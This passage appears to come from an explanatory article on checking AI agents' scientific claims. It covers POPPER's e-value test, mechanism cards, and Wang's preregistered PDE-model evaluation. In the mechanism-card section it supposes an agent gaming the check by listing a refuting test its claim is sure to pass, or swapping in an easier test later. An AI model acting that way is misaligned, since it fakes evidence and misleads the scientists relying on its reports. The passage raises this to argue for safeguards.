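3. A second agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value.
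4. The system converts the p-value into a number called an e-value and multiplies it by those from earlier rounds. If the product reaches 10, POPPER declares the claim validated. Otherwise it runs another test, up to a set limit.

The conversion formula is e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1. The paper's figures imply that κ is 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. If there is no relationship, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the average of 0.5/√p over that range is exactly 1.

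The product therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, because with a higher chance they could stop at $10 and come out ahead on average. Likewise, POPPER should validate a nonexistent relationship at most 10% of the time, even though it checks the results after each test.

The next table follows one of the paper's examples, the claim that a gene called ZAP70 regulates production of the immune protein interleukin-2.

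| Test | p-value | Evidence multiplied by | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the proteins physically interact? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the genes' activity rise and fall together? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that affect ZAP70's activity matter? | None | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Are rare ZAP70 variants linked to immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The paper gives no result for the third test, but its final product is correct only if that test's p-value was treated as 1. The claim passed because 31 is above 10.

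Huang and colleagues measured the error rate by shuffling the columns of their data so that no real relationships remained. The table shows how often three versions of the system still validated a claim. The target was 10%.

| Version | Claims from published research | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance ratings | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
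| Standard way of combining p-values (Fisher's) | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

With the original data, POPPER validated 58% to 64% of the claims that were supposed to be true. Without the relevance ratings, an agent could count a statistically significant but irrelevant result as support. The error rate also depended on the language model. The figures in the table are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 claims. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the agents choose relevant tests and analyze them correctly.

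The guarantee also covers only part of a mechanism claim. The system tries to refute the statement that there is no relationship, whereas Karl Popper, after whom it is named, argued that scientists should try to refute their theories. "Low barometer readings cause storms" would pass easily, because the readings really are related to storms. Shuffled data contain no such misleading correlations, so the measured error rates don't show how often POPPER would validate a real correlation with the wrong explanation. A negative result also counts little against a claim, as the ZAP70 example shows, because the worst possible p-value only halves the product.

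Fa and Culjak raise the related objection that POPPER has only analyzed existing databases. Huang and colleagues designed POPPER to accept laboratory experiments as well, so in principle it could be used for the kind of test Fa and Culjak want.

Huang and colleagues warn that limiting the error rate doesn't ensure that validated claims are true, because that also depends on how many of the tested claims are true. If only 5 of 100 claims are true, and POPPER validates 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, it validates about 3 true claims and 9 or 10 false ones. Huang and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for anyone testing many claims at once.

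### Writing down what would refute the claim

McCormick proposes that anyone who presents an explanation as a mechanism attach a "mechanism card". The card states the author's assumptions about the mechanism and the measurements, what those assumptions settle or leave open, and at least one result that would rule the mechanism out.

Here is a made-up card for the claim that carbon deposits on a catalyst's active sites are slowing a reaction:

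- **Assumed about the mechanism:** the temperature and the incoming gas stay the same, and a covered site does nothing.
- **Assumed about the measurements:** the sensor is as accurate on day 30 as on day 1.
- **Settled and left open:** the catalyst itself has become less active, but its metal particles might have merged into larger ones with less surface area.
- **Would refute the claim:** burning off the deposits doesn't restore the reaction rate.

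This card shows that a drifting sensor would undermine the whole argument and that merged particles are the main rival explanation. Burning off the deposits is a good test because it should restore the rate if deposits caused the decline, but not if the particles had merged. Schupbach also holds that a test adds support by ruling out a rival.

An agent could also fill in the card with a test that its claim is almost sure to pass. For example, it could write that the claim is refuted if the rate stops falling next month, but merged particles would also cause a further decline. Requiring a refuting result is therefore not enough unless someone also asks which rival explanation would fail the test. If nobody can think of one, Eulig's regime-shift check at least provides a prediction for nearby conditions.

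When several mechanisms remain possible, McCormick wants the author to list them and say which conclusions hold under all of them. The catalyst's owner might learn that the catalyst needs attention under either explanation, but that cleaning will help under only one.

One objection is that this standard is too strict, because science often makes progress with partial evidence. McCormick agrees that partial evidence is useful and applies the standard only when someone claims to have discovered a mechanism that would hold under intervention. Another objection is that scientists can choose the simplest explanation. McCormick replies that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption and belongs on the card. The proposal is sensible, but McCormick doesn't test whether cards lead to fewer wrong claims.

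### Fixing the variations before seeing the verdicts

Wang (2026), for example, set the terms in advance in *When Does AI for PDEs Yield Scientific Evidence?* Wang tested trained models that solve partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe processes such as water flow and heat spread. Researchers usually rank such models by their average error over the whole solution. Wang also measured how often each model's output was good enough to support a specific claim, such as that the average water height in one region falls within a certain range.

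Wang wrote 104 such claims and fixed their ranges and the rules for judging them before seeing the results. For each claim's margin of error, Wang used the model's largest error on that quantity in 19 separate cases. A twentieth case of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of a larger error, so the true value should fall within this margin of the model's output 95% of the time. The output supports the claim only if all values within the margin lie in the claimed range.

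The most accurate model often wasn't the one that supported the most claims. On time-dependent problems, OmniArch-B had the lowest error and supported 36% of claims on average, while VCNeF had nearly twice the error and supported 49%. In 16 more detailed comparisons, the most accurate model and the one that supported the most claims were clearly different in 9 and the same in 4, and the other 3 were unclear.

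Wang then checked whether those nine differences depended on particular choices. Each of the 72 variations, also fixed before the verdicts, changed one thing, such as the boundary of a claim, the required level of confidence or the models included. The winners still differed in 58 variations, matched in 5 and were unclear in 9. Wang varied only the comparisons that had shown a difference, so 58 of 72 indicates how stable those differences are, not how common they are.

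Models with the same overall accuracy can differ in whether they support a claim, because overall accuracy doesn't show where a model's errors fall. Suppose the claim is that the water in a harbor is at least 1.00 meter deep on average, and the true average is 1.05 meters. Suppose also that three models have the same average error over the whole map.

| Model | Estimate for the harbor | Interval | Supports the claim? |
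|---|---|---|---|
| Errors mostly outside the harbor | 1.04 ± 0.02 m | 1.02 to 1.06 m | Yes |
| Errors in the harbor, too shallow | 1.01 ± 0.05 m | 0.96 to 1.06 m | No |
| Errors in the harbor, too deep | 1.09 ± 0.05 m | 1.04 to 1.14 m | Yes |

Wang confirmed both effects by altering the models' output while keeping overall accuracy nearly constant. Moving errors into the region a claim was about reduced the share of supported claims by 18 percentage points, and reversing the errors' direction so that they worked against the claim reduced it by 15 points. A tester who changes the conditions should therefore check the quantity the claim is about, because average accuracy could stay the same while the evidence for the claim disappears.

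These claims are about values rather than causes, so Wang's results don't show whether any model learned a mechanism. The procedure could still be used for mechanism claims. If the variations are fixed in advance, no one can drop the inconvenient ones later, but an author can still choose easy ones at the start.

For the catalyst, the agent could write the card, and a chemist who suspects merged particles could choose the test. Before burning off the deposits, they would agree on how much of the lost activity must return, perhaps 80%, and on how many times to repeat the test if it fails. If the rate recovers, the result counts against the chemist's explanation. If it doesn't, the agent can't replace the test with one that is easier to pass.
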